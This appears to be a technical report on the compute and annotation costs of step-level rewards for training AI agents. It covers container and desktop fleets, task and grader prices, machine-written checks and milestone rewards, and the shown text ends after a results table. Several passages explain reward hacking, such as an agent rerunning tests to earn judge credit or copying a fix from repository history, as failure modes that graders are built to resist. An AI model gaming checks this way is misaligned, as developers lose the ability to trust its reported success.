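# Compute and annotation cost of producing step-level rewards for agent training

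## What a step-level reward is and how its cost is counted

A step-level reward is a numerical score for one action that an AI agent takes during training. The usual alternative is an outcome reward, which is one score for a whole attempt at a task, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Both are used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. An outcome reward is often cheap because a computer can check the final result of many tasks. Scoring the intermediate steps costs more, and the cost may include machine time, fees for calls to another model, or wages for the people who write checks and label actions.

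An agent here is a language model that acts over many turns through tools, a browser, a shell or a screen. Suppose its task is to fix a date parser that crashes on 29 February. The agent searches the software repository for the parser, and the shell returns a list of files. That action and the environment's response together make up one step. In later steps the agent opens a file, runs the existing tests, reads the error message, edits a function and runs the tests again. After about 50 steps it submits its fix, and a script runs further tests that the agent has not seen. The full sequence of steps is a trajectory. A rollout is a run of the agent in the environment that produces a trajectory, or the remainder of one.

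A training run repeats this at scale. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, an engineering study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) divide the training system into three parts. The generator runs the model to produce rollouts. The environment executes the actions and returns a reward. The trainer uses the scored rollouts to adjust the model's weights, which it then sends back to the generator. In two of their experiments, each update used 512 rollouts, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. If each rollout had 50 steps, an update would include 25,600 steps. Step-level rewards would then add about $26 to the update at a tenth of a cent per step, or $25,600 at a dollar per step.

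### How GRPO uses an outcome reward

Most open-weight models train with some variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The method samples several attempts at the same task, usually 8 or 16, and scores each one against the group. The quantity it computes is the advantage: how much better an action or attempt did than the average alternative. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of reward sources, give the advantage of attempt *i* as

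advantage of *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for that attempt. Say the agent tries the date bug eight times and two attempts pass the final tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The trainer then makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and the text of the failed ones less so. An older method, PPO, typically gets its baseline from a second model of about the same size as the agent. GRPO's group average takes that model's place and saves the memory and computation it would have used.

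All 50 steps of an attempt receive the same advantage. If the agent finds the cause of the crash at step 12 but at step 31 deletes a line that another module needs, the final tests fail and the reward is 0. The update then discourages both steps equally. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that with only a final score, every step of a failed trajectory has zero return, so the return doesn't distinguish useful progress from mistakes. In a successful attempt, the update also reinforces unhelpful steps, such as twenty steps spent in the wrong file before the agent fixed the bug.

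Outcome rewards are still useful because, over many attempts, helpful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so the average update favours them. But this information accumulates slowly, and each further attempt requires a full rollout. If every attempt in a group passes, or every one fails, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no information. When Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis trained GLM-5, an open-weight model, on coding tasks, all 16 attempts succeeded on an average of 55% of problems. A step-level reward could still distinguish between those attempts, for instance by scoring a direct fix higher than a meandering one.

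### What there is to pay for

The cost of step-level rewards comes from five sources. Environment execution is the machine time that a repository, browser or desktop uses while the agent acts in it. A programmatic check is code that inspects the environment's state or output and returns a score, and someone has to write and debug it. Judge inference is the cost of running a judge model, which is a language model that reads a trajectory and scores it or its steps. Rollout-based estimation, also called Monte Carlo estimation, values a step by the share of continuations from it that succeed, so the generator and the environment have to run again for each continuation. Human labels require people to read and mark the steps, which Yang and colleagues note becomes more costly as reasoning gets longer and interactions span more steps.

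A process reward model (PRM) is trained to predict step-level rewards. Developers first collect labels from annotators, a judge or extra rollouts, then train the PRM on them. After that, scoring a new step only requires running the PRM, so the upfront cost of labeling and training is spread over all the steps it scores.

These expenses differ in when they fall due. Writing a check costs money once, while a judge charges for every trajectory it reads. The following sum puts them on one scale:

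cost per scored step = *F* / (*N* × *T*) + *m*

*F* is the fixed cost, the money or compute a developer spends once, for example to write a check or train a judge. *N* is the number of trajectories scored, and *T* is the number of steps in each. The marginal cost, *m*, is the cost of scoring one more step.

The cost per step can depend heavily on *N*. A check might cost $1,000 to write and almost nothing to run. If it scores 100 trajectories of 50 steps, each scored step costs 20 cents. If it scores 512 rollouts in each of a hundred updates, each step costs 0.04 cents. But *N* may include only the trajectories that share the fixed cost. A check for the 29 February bug doesn't work for any other bug, so if the agent attempts that task only 16 times, each step costs $1.25.

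The ordinary rollout is a cost of training, because the agent has to act in an environment whichever reward it trains on. Only the environment time that scoring adds belongs in *m*. Discarded rollouts can also raise the cost of each usable score. In one SemiAnalysis run, the generator launched more rollouts than the trainer needed and discarded 60% of them, which were unfinished or broken. A system that scored every step as it happened would have scored those steps too. If the discarded rollouts were as long as the others, each score that reached the trainer would have cost two and a half times the nominal amount.

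### Fifty steps and $2.95 an hour

Methods priced per trajectory can be compared with methods priced per step only at a stated trajectory length. The reference trajectory here has 50 steps, which is realistic for current coding agents but towards the long end. In the GLM-5 run, the average number of tool calls per attempt rose from 20 to 51 during training, while another run in the same study averaged 12. A long reference trajectory favours methods with a flat fee, because the fee is spread over more steps. A judge that costs 5 cents per trajectory costs 0.1 cents per step at 50 steps and about 0.4 cents at 12.

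Computation is priced here at $2.95 per hour for one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. EconoTimes reported that price on 28 November in *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, a GPU-second costs about 0.08 cents, so a score that takes one GPU-second per step adds about 4 cents to the cost of the reference trajectory.

There is no single market price for an H100-hour. The $2.95 is an implied price, and in mid-October EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed rentals at $2.74 and the median advertised rate at $3.53. Using the completed-rental price would lower a GPU-based cost by 7%, and using the advertised rate would raise it by 20%, which matters little when two methods differ tenfold. The type of GPU matters more. The H200, a later model, rented for $6.88 an hour in late November,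 so pricing H200-hours at the H100 rate would understate their cost by more than half.

Providers often charge for judge models by the token, a unit of text. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices plunged, and attributes the plunge to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A year-old judge bill therefore probably overstates what the same work costs today, while a GPU bill from the start of 2026 probably understates it. From here on, this report gives costs in dollars per scored step at these reference values wherever a source publishes enough for the conversion, and states the assumptions beside each figure.

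### Waiting time and label accuracy

The formula leaves out two important things. One is waiting time, when training sits idle because a score or an environment response has not arrived. In the SemiAnalysis experiments, the trainer was idle for between 30% and 74% of the run. The 74% figure comes from the GLM-5 run, whose trainer used 128 H200 GPUs. At $6.88 per GPU-hour, the idle time cost about $650 per hour of training.

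Most of that delay came from slow text generation and from discarding many finished groups whose attempts had all scored alike, not from scoring. But slow scoring holds up the same queue. Chen and colleagues list the type of reward among the factors that determine speed: simple code checks return quickly, judge models take longer, and scoring every turn takes a different amount of time from scoring only the finished attempt. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by letting the generator run ahead of the trainer, but the trainer then learns from attempts produced by an older version of the model, which harms learning beyond some point. Two rewards with the same *m* can therefore differ in how long a run takes or how stale its data are.

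The other missing quantity is label accuracy, the share of step scores that are correct. Consistent errors are a bigger problem than random ones, which tend to average out over many steps, because training pushes the agent towards whatever earns the score. If a judge gives credit each time the agent runs the tests, the agent can learn to run them repeatedly without fixing anything. Raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted to measure is called reward hacking. Yang and colleagues argue that feedback is easier to exploit in this way the less it depends on independent evidence. A real test run provides much more of that evidence than a model's opinion of the agent's own account of its work.

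### When the cheap label is the dearer one

Developers ultimately care about how often the trained agent succeeds at its tasks, given a fixed total budget for rollouts, scoring and training. Within the same budget, cheaper labels can easily produce an agent that succeeds less often than one trained with more expensive labels.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a trajectory costs $1 to produce, or about twenty minutes on an H100. A cheaper label costs 0.1 cents per step and is right 80% of the time, while a more accurate one costs 1 cent per step and is right 90% of the time. Over 50 steps, the cheaper label adds 5 cents per trajectory and the more accurate one adds 50 cents. A $10,000 budget therefore buys about 9,500 trajectories with the cheaper label and about 6,700 with the more accurate one, so a tenfold increase in label price reduces the amount of data by about 30%.

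If each label is a verdict of good or bad that errs at random and is right with probability *p*, the average measured gap between good and bad actions shrinks to (2*p* − 1) times the true gap, and the number of labels needed to detect a small gap grows roughly as 1/(2*p* − 1)². By this measure, a trajectory with 90% accurate labels counts as 0.64 of a perfectly labelled one, and a trajectory with 80% accurate labels counts as 0.36. The $10,000 then buys the equivalent of about 4,300 perfectly labelled trajectories with the 90% accurate labels and 3,400 with the 80% accurate ones, even though the more accurate labels cost ten times as much each.

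The choice of label depends heavily on the price of a rollout. If a trajectory cost 5 cents to produce instead of $1, the total would be 10 cents with the cheap label and 55 cents with the better one, and the cheap label would be the better value by a wide margin. With no step labels, the budget covers 10,000 attempts at $1 each with outcome rewards alone. A step-level reward is worth buying only if it gives better results than that.

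Experiments at equal budget are more informative than this arithmetic. Chen and colleagues compared dependency-aware reward shaping (DARS) with GiGPO using the same training budget. In DARS, a language model reads each finished trajectory and marks which parts of the task each step completed, broke or repaired. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that compares actions the agent took from the same recurring state. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, DARS raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over GiGPO. This is good evidence that better step scores can improve the final agent, but it doesn't show which method has the lower total cost, because DARS also needs a model to annotate every trajectory and GiGPO does not.

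## Running the environment: containers and virtual machines

An agent has to carry out a step before the step can be scored. Suppose the agent runs the existing tests in the date-parser task. The model first generates some reasoning and a command, which takes GPU time. The harness, a program that connects the model to its tools, passes the command to the environment, where ordinary processors run the tests. The harness then adds the output to the text the model reads before its next action. A desktop agent goes through the same cycle with mouse clicks and screenshots. Both sides spend some time idle, because the environment has to wait while the model generates, and the model can't continue this attempt until the tests finish.

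Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the environment's part alone. They divide it as follows:

environment time = creation + readiness + sum of the action times + orchestration

For each attempt, the environment has to be created and become ready once, and every step then adds the time to run an action. The software that coordinates the environments adds further delay. Researchers at Daytona, which sells such environments, ran fixed sequences of commands on four kinds of environment, with no model involved. A 150-step attempt took 23.4 seconds on the fastest and 42.5 seconds on the slowest, or about 0.16 to 0.28 seconds per step. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110, but a long attempt spreads that time over many steps. The researchers tested only one Python library, so a project with slow tests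 could take much longer.

### Text games, code containers and desktops

A text game such as ALFWorld is a small program that returns a few sentences of text for each command. Published running costs for text games are hard to find, probably because they are negligible next to the cost of the model.

A coding agent needs a container, which is an isolated workspace on a shared machine. The container holds the repository and the exact software the repository depends on, and it starts from an image, a stored copy of that software. *MegaFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes Alibaba's system for running coding agents, reports that the images for two common collections of coding tasks, SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, fill more than 25 terabytes. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a platform with more than 25,000 images and over 10,000 containers running at once.

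A desktop agent usually needs a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, applications and screen. Each machine's disk takes up about 24 gigabytes if copies don't share data.

### A fleet of code containers

Amazon's Sandman is the best-documented container fleet for coding tasks. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026, with up to 432 Nvidia B200 GPUs active at once. The runs trained an open-weight model on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The runs used 3.13 million containers, about 1.24 million for the agent's attempts and 1.89 million for the final tests, which run in a fresh container. The cluster had 378 CPU machines with 96 virtual cores each.

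Each container normally reserves two cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. At Amazon's list price, a machine with 96 cores and 192 gigabytes costs $4.75 per hour. A container's share of that is 9.9 cents per hour by cores, or 19.8 cents by memory. Memory is the tighter limit because the machine has enough cores for 46 containers but only enough memory for 21.

Yan and colleagues estimate that containers added between 1.7% and 4.0% to the GPU bill in three of their four campaigns. They used the on-demand list price for GPUs, about $20 per B200-hour. If a developer rents GPUs for less, containers would account for more of the total.

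Most of the money spent on running containers pays for time when they are waiting for the model to produce the next action. In sampled attempts, this wait took up 74–91% of the container's running time. The container has to keep running in the meantime because the next command may depend on an edited file or a process that is still running. In a separate sample, containers used on average only 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory they had reserved.

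MegaFlow reserves even more per task. Each task gets its own machine with eight cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and takes about 100 minutes. Running 2,000 tasks this way cost $1,006, or 50 cents each, and the processors were only 5–10% busy. This was still cheaper than putting 50 tasks on each 208-core machine, which cost $1,470 in Zhang and colleagues' test. On the big machines, containers competed for the network while downloading their images, and start-up averaged 13 minutes at 1,000 simultaneous tasks. A pool of small machines that stayed on between tasks kept the average start-up time below one minute. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba uses MegaFlow for production training.

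Some developers pay almost nothing to run the environment. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) describes containers that run on the spare processor cores of the GPU servers. Each task needs roughly one core, so 16 servers can host 512 tasks, at 32 per server. NVIDIA expects harder tasks may eventually need more cores than the servers can spare.

### A fleet of desktops

*OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) got the price of running desktops below that of Amazon's code containers by putting many desktops on each machine and letting them share its cores. Each desktop uses the processor heavily in short bursts, so processor capacity was the limit when a machine ran only a few. With many desktops, the bursts rarely coincided and the limit became memory, which is much cheaper to add.

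In their price comparison, a 96-core machine with 192 gigabytes of memory held 36 desktops at $2.10 each per day, while a similar machine with 768 gigabytes held 128 at $0.78 each. By these figures, the second machine costs about a third more and runs three and a half times as many desktops. An 88-core machine with a different processor and the same 768 gigabytes lowered the price to $0.23 per desktop per day.

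In OSGym, the desktops on a machine share one base disk, and each stores only the parts it changes. This reduced the disk space for 128 desktops from 3.1 terabytes to 366 gigabytes and the time to prepare each disk from 30 seconds to 0.8 seconds. OSGym creates all the desktops before training starts and resets each one between tasks.

In the main demonstration, 1,024 desktops ran in parallel and produced 2,863 trajectories with 42,835 steps. Generation took 121 seconds, compared with 115,654 seconds (about 32 hours, or about 2.7 seconds per step) on a single desktop. Qin and colleagues don't report how much of the time per step went to the model and how much to the environment.

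The cloud bill was $43, or 0.10 cents per step, but renting 1,024 desktops for 121 seconds at $0.23 to $0.78 per desktop per day should cost only $0.33 to $1.12. The 121-second generation time excludes overhead such as machine set-up, which probably accounts for most of the $43. For a short job on a large fleet, preparation can easily cost more than running the steps.

### GPUs that wait for the slowest attempt

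Idle GPUs cost much more than idle containers. Amazon's smaller runs used 16 GPUs, eight to train the model and eight to generate text. In two campaigns of that size, the training GPUs spent 74–78% of their time waiting for data. That idle time wastes about $120 per hour at list price, while the containers for such a run cost $5–13 per hour.

Yan and colleagues traced which part of an attempt the trainer was waiting for:

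- Starting the agent's container took at most 0.9% of total training time.
- Starting a fresh container for the final tests took 4.5–6.8%.
- Running the tests took 8–11% with one test suite, and 38% in a production campaign that used up to two.

The final tests therefore delayed training more than container start-up did. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes another system for training coding agents, also reports that the agent's work takes up most of an attempt. In that system, set-up and testing take little time on average but are occasionally very slow.

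Rare delays matter because the model trains on attempts in groups. Suppose seven of eight attempts finish in 5 minutes and the last takes 20. If the trainer waits for the whole group and no other attempts fill the free places, the generator uses 55 of the 160 available attempt-minutes, or 34%. Actual differences can be larger. In one run by Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a single attempt took 7,500 seconds, more than two hours. NVIDIA reports about 20 minutes per training step for software tasks, compared with around seven for its other environments.

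The usual solution is asynchronous training, in which the generator starts new attempts as soon as places become free and the trainer updates the model from whichever groups are complete. In PipelineRL, the trainer also sends new weights to the generator while attempts are still running, so an attempt may begin with an older version of the model and finish with a newer one. To keep the data from becoming too old, developers limit how many updates the trainer may be ahead of the version that started the attempt. Two of the SemiAnalysis runs allowed 16 updates, but NVIDIA found four too many for its software tasks, so the workable limit probably depends on the model and the training method.

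A system can also interrupt a slow attempt and finish it in a later batch. It must then keep the container, with its files as the agent left them, until the attempt resumes (saving and restoring this state uses additional resources). A newer model then continues from half-finished edits that it might never have made. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low success rate in one of their runs.

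A simpler remedy is a time limit. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an open coding agent, stopped the final tests after 5 minutes, whereas the official benchmark allows 30. Its developers also excluded from training any attempt that took more than 20 minutes to generate, so the compute used on those attempts did not contribute to training.

Running more attempts at once keeps the GPUs busier but puts more strain on the environments. DeepSWE started 512 containers per update, and the combined load from these and parallel experiments crashed the software that managed the containers. When the SemiAnalysis team and its partners tried 960 simultaneous attempts, some containers failed and others took an hour to start because of a resource limit on their account with the container provider.

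In Amazon's tests, starting a pool of containers in advance shortened the wait for a test container from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but raised total reserved processor time to about 2.5 times its previous level. Updates after the first took 8.7 seconds less on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds less to 21.0 seconds more. The experiment had only three pairs of runs, so it doesn't establish whether the pool sped up training.

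### Replacing the environment with a model

Some researchers avoid running the real environment by training a language model to predict its responses. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, DreamGym. Its model reads the task, the history so far and similar past attempts, then reasons about what the agent's action would do and describes the next state in text. It also predicts an outcome reward, but not step-level rewards.

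In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was possible but expensive, agents trained only in DreamGym matched agents trained in the real environment with GRPO and PPO. Training first in simulation and then in the real environment beat real training from scratch by more than 40% and used less than a tenth of the real data. This suggests that an agent can learn a lot from imperfect predictions, at least early in training. DreamGym still needs recorded attempts from the real environment to train its predictor.

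*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to software. The agent still searches and edits real files, since these operations need few resources. When the agent runs code, a model predicts the output. When the agent submits its fix, a second model predicts the test report and whether the attempt passed. The main saving is in preparation, because nobody has to build a working container for every repository, and some repositories are very hard to build.

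On SWE-bench Verified, fine-tuning on example attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 6.2% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning with simulated feedback then raised it to 55.0%. A smaller model gained 4.4 points in the second stage. These results show that simulated feedback can improve an agent, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace real tests throughout a long training run.

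The predictions also introduce errors that running the real tests would avoid, and predicting a pass for broken code encourages reward hacking. To make its predictions more accurate, SWE-World gives its models the correct fix but hides it from the agent, so it can't be used in this form for tasks without a known solution.

A predicted step that takes one second on an H100 costs about 0.08 cents, similar to the cost of renting a container for that step. Simulation makes most sense where the real environment is hard to build, slow or impossible to reset, and much less sense where a working container already exists.

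*SWE-RM* (2025) keeps the real container but replaces test runs with a model that reads the agent's attempt and scores it. Test suites can be unreliable, especially when a model wrote them, and the model's finer scores can also distinguish between attempts that all pass. The paper reports faster learning and better performance, though a model's score is easier to exploit than a real test run.

### The environment's cost per step

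A fleet's cost per step is the hourly price of one copy of the environment, multiplied by the length of the attempt in hours and divided by the number of steps. The figures below cover only the environment and assume that the 50-step reference trajectory takes 20 minutes, the point at which DeepSWE cut off generation.

| Environment | Price per copy per hour | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Code container, two cores (Yan and colleagues) | 9.9–19.8 cents | 0.07–0.13 cents |
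| Code container, own eight-core machine (Zhang and colleagues) | 30 cents | 0.20 cents |
| Desktop, 36 per machine (Qin and colleagues) | 8.8 cents | 0.06 cents |
| Desktop, 128 per machine (Qin and colleagues) | 1.0–3.3 cents | 0.006–0.02 cents |

Desktops are cheaper here only because OSGym runs many of them on each machine, while the code fleets reserve cores that sit mostly idle. Running time affects cost just as much. At MegaFlow's figure of 100 minutes per task, a 50-step attempt would cost 1 cent per step. OSGym's actual cost was 0.10 cents per step, well above its rental rate. A reasonable working estimate is 0.1 cents per step for either kind of environment, with about 1 cent as a high case for code.

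DeepSWE's training run gives a rough idea of the GPU cost, which comes on top of the environment cost. It used 64 H100s for six days, which costs about $27,200 at $2.95 per GPU-hour. If the run covered the 200 updates that Together AI mentions, with 512 attempts each, an attempt cost 27 cents, or about 0.5 cents per step at 50 steps, including training. The environment would then add about a fifth to the GPU bill.

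## Programmatic checks: what a written grader costs

For the date-parser task, the programmatic check is the set of final tests. For a task on a website, it can be a short program that inspects the site's data or the agent's answer. In an example from *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), the check requires the name "Reed-Hill Apartments". Such a lookup takes a fraction of a second. Nearly all of the work comes earlier, when a person or a model decides what counts as success, writes the code and makes sure that an agent can't pass without doing the task.

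### The price of a human-built task

Developers usually buy or build a check together with the task's instructions. For an article published by the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that sell training environments. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, though in rare cases an especially complex software task could cost $20,000.

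The environment may cost extra. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a close copy of a complex product such as Slack. In *Don't build an RL environment startup*, the newsletter writer andersonbcdefg gives prices of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of the business applications Linear and Salesforce.

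One copy can support hundreds of tasks, and laboratories reuse it for later models. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 per task and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500. Two founders say exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

Much of the work goes into preventing reward hacking. For example, if a container holds the repository's later history, a coding agent may find the real fix there and copy it, passing the tests without solving the problem. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for such loopholes.

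The task also has to be hard enough that some attempts fail and easy enough that some pass. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. If the model never succeeds, the seller may have to pay another person to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it is solvable.

Human-built tasks still cost about as much later in 2026. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) put expert authoring at $500 to $1,000 per task in September. The researchers have a stake in this figure because they compare it with the cost of their own system, which replaces the experts with a model. Actual sale prices may differ.

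### What the price comes to per step

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that laboratories should pay for expensive tasks because training on a task costs even more than buying it. They assume that an average attempt uses 500,000 tokens, that a million tokens cost $15, and that a training run makes 64 attempts at each task:

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task per run

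If a laboratory uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task could waste more than that in compute. According to a prediction from August 2025, laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The prices above are mostly lower, though laboratories don't publish what they pay for their best tasks.

The three work at Mechanize, which sells such tasks, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their inputs are also somewhat high. The 500,000 tokens were a projection for the following year, and typical attempts at the time of writing used about 100,000. The $15 was xAI's list price for Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat this as the opportunity cost of the compute, because xAI could have sold the same tokens to customers. A laboratory with spare capacity gives up less, since the list price presumably includes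 a profit margin.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a much lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for training on a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's 320 attempts fall within that range, but it assumes $7.50 per attempt, so the estimates differ mainly in the price of an attempt. The DeepSWE run cost roughly 27 cents per attempt, which supports the lower price, but it trained a much smaller model than Grok 4.

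One reader replied that Redwood's estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100. The reader thought a lab would want about 100 updates with about 100 attempts each, or 10,000 attempts in total. That is plausible for an environment with many tasks, but it seems too many for one task, because an agent would often master the task long before then. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the agent passes it about 70% of the time.

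For a $1,000 task, with Mechanize's 64 attempts in each of five runs and 50 steps per attempt, the cost is

$1,000 / (64 × 5 × 50) = 6.25 cents per step

On the same assumptions, generating each step costs 15 cents. With Redwood's figures, the task costs 2 to 20 cents per step and generation costs 0.2 to 2 cents, so buying a $1,000 task would cost at least as much as training on it. In both cases, the task provides only an outcome reward.

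### Checks that a model writes

Machine-written tasks cost far less. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports generating 1,118 simulated app environments, each with a check in code, for $302.12, or 27 cents per environment. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports generating 1,040 environments for $80, or about 8 cents each.

Even a low-priced check may take several steps to produce. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) use three models to create tasks for desktop agents. One model proposes a task and a check in Python. A second reviews the instructions and the check's logic. A third acts in a running desktop to test whether the goal is reachable and the check scores the result correctly. If either review finds a problem, the task can go back for another round.

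This costs $0.93 to $1.01 per accepted task. The system produced more than 24,000 tasks, including nearly 3,000 that the researchers considered good enough for reinforcement learning. Dividing the cost of the whole collection among those 3,000 gives only about $8 per task.

In AutoGym, a model specifies the solution and the conditions for success before it builds the environment and phrases the question. The system calculates the correct answer by running the solution in the finished environment, so the check doesn't depend on an answer that a model made up in advance. A batch of 50 tasks costs $100 to $200.

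The table spreads these prices over Mechanize's 320 attempts of 50 steps. The human-built rows exclude the price of a website or product copy.

| Task and check | Price per task | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Human-built (Barber and Denain) | $200–2,000 | 1.3–12.5 cents |
| Human-built (Noronha and colleagues) | $500–1,000 | 3.1–6.3 cents |
| Machine-written (Noronha and colleagues) | $2–4 | 0.013–0.025 cents |
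| Machine-written (Lv and colleagues) | $0.93–1.01 | 0.006 cents |
| Machine-written (*GUI-GENESIS*) | 27 cents | 0.002 cents |
| Machine-written (*ClawEnvKit*) | 8 cents | 0.0005 cents |

For coding tasks, developers can often reuse checks that others have already written. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection that started from 450,000 code changes on GitHub, many of which came with tests. An automated pipeline ran the tests before and after each change. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original changes.

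Machine-written checks often contain errors. In one AutoGym experiment, a model wrote 350 candidate tasks, and 57% of them appeared hard for Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model at the time. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained and 39% were hard. Much of the apparent difficulty had therefore come from faulty environments, answers or checks. An agent training on the original set would have received zero reward for tasks it had no fair chance of passing. Human inspectors reviewed every remaining task, and the generation price probably doesn't include their labour.

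GUI-GENESIS has a similar problem. About 83% of its environments passed their own verification, but the developers kept the rest so that the tasks would match those used for training in the real apps. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained with such tasks, also warns that automated graders may be incomplete, inconsistent or open to exploitation.

Developers can test a check automatically by giving it solutions whose correct score they already know. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports such a test on a sample of 100 machine-made tasks, in which all the reference solutions received full marks. In the subsets that the researchers tested further, solutions that left out a required operation never received full marks, and harmless changes in the order of queries did not affect the score. Such tests find checks that are obviously too lenient or too strict, but an agent in training may still discover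 a loophole that nobody thought to test.

SCALECUA used its cheap, machine-written tasks to train a 9-billion-parameter model that completed 68.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, and beat much larger open models. This result is evidence against Mechanize's claim that cheap tasks waste compute, at least for models of this size. Testing the claim directly would require training the same model on expensive tasks with the same total budget.

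### From a final check to step-level rewards

A developer can split a task into subgoals to get scores before the end of an attempt. When an agent fails a task, SCALECUA finds the earliest step where the agent went wrong. It then turns the intermediate goals into new, easier tasks, each with its own starting state and check. At about $1 per task, five subgoals would cost about $5. The agent still receives one outcome reward per attempt, but each attempt has fewer steps, so it is easier to tell which actions deserve credit.

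A developer can also test the state of the environment during the attempt. Suppose the final check for an office task has four conditions, which are the right file, the right total, the right recipient and a sent message. After each step, the system can count how many conditions are true and reward the change. A step that makes one more condition true earns 0.25, and a step that undoes one loses 0.25. Rewarding the change prevents an agent from collecting credit repeatedly by sending the same file back and forth.

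If the final check consists of separate conditions, state tests require little extra writing. Running them is nearly free when the program only looks up a few values. Software tests can be much slower. Running a 30-second test suite after each of 50 steps would add 25 minutes to the attempt. Each run would cost 0.08 to 0.17 cents at Amazon's container prices, and the delay may also leave GPUs idle. The system could run the tests only after edits, but it would then give no credit for finding the cause of the date bug at step 12, because reading a file doesn't change any test result.

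Checks on the steps an agent takes can reward this kind of progress. In an AutoGym example, the agent has to find out whether a group of suppliers delivers on time often enough. The correct rate is 81.25%, below the required 90%. Besides the answer, the grader checks whether the agent retrieved all 96 relevant deliveries (the first page shows only 50 rows) and whether it looked up the required rate in the policy table. Noronha and colleagues use these conditions to grade the whole attempt, but a training system could credit the step at which the agent first meets each one. The drawback is that somebody has to specify the steps to check, and a good agent may solve the task another way.

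### ADMIRE: milestones from successful attempts

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, get their intermediate goals from the agent's own successes. Their method, ADMIRE, trains agents that operate Android phones. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times, and an ordinary programmatic check decides which attempts succeeded.
2. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, reads a successful attempt and lists its essential steps as milestones. For adding a contact, these might be opening the contacts app, tapping the button for a new contact, entering the details and saving.
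3. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, turns the next milestone and a short description of the agent's action into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. If the similarity is above 0.75, the step has reached the milestone. Milestones count only in order.
4. When the agent succeeds by a better route, GPT-4o revises the list.

In a successful attempt, only steps that reach a milestone earn an extra reward, equal to their similarity score. This avoids reinforcing the unnecessary steps in between. In a failed attempt, every step earns something:

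milestone reward = *k* / *K* + 0.5 × *s*

*K* is the number of milestones, *k* is the number the attempt reached, and *s* is a step's similarity score if it reaches a milestone and zero otherwise. If a failed attempt reaches two of four milestones, each ordinary step earns 0.5, and a milestone step with a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.9.

The trainer multiplies the milestone reward by a weight that starts at 0.3 and slowly declines, then adds the outcome reward. A step in a failed attempt can therefore earn at most 0.45 from milestones, while every step in a successful attempt earns 1 from the outcome alone. This makes it hard for an agent to earn more by collecting milestones than by finishing the task.

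Zheng and colleagues compared several rewards on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, and on MobileMiniWob++, a set of smaller interface tasks that they didn't use for training. The table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome reward | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o judges each step | 36.2% | 58.8% |
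| Fixed milestones written by people | 41.4% | 63.0% |
| ADMIRE | 44.0% | 61.1% |

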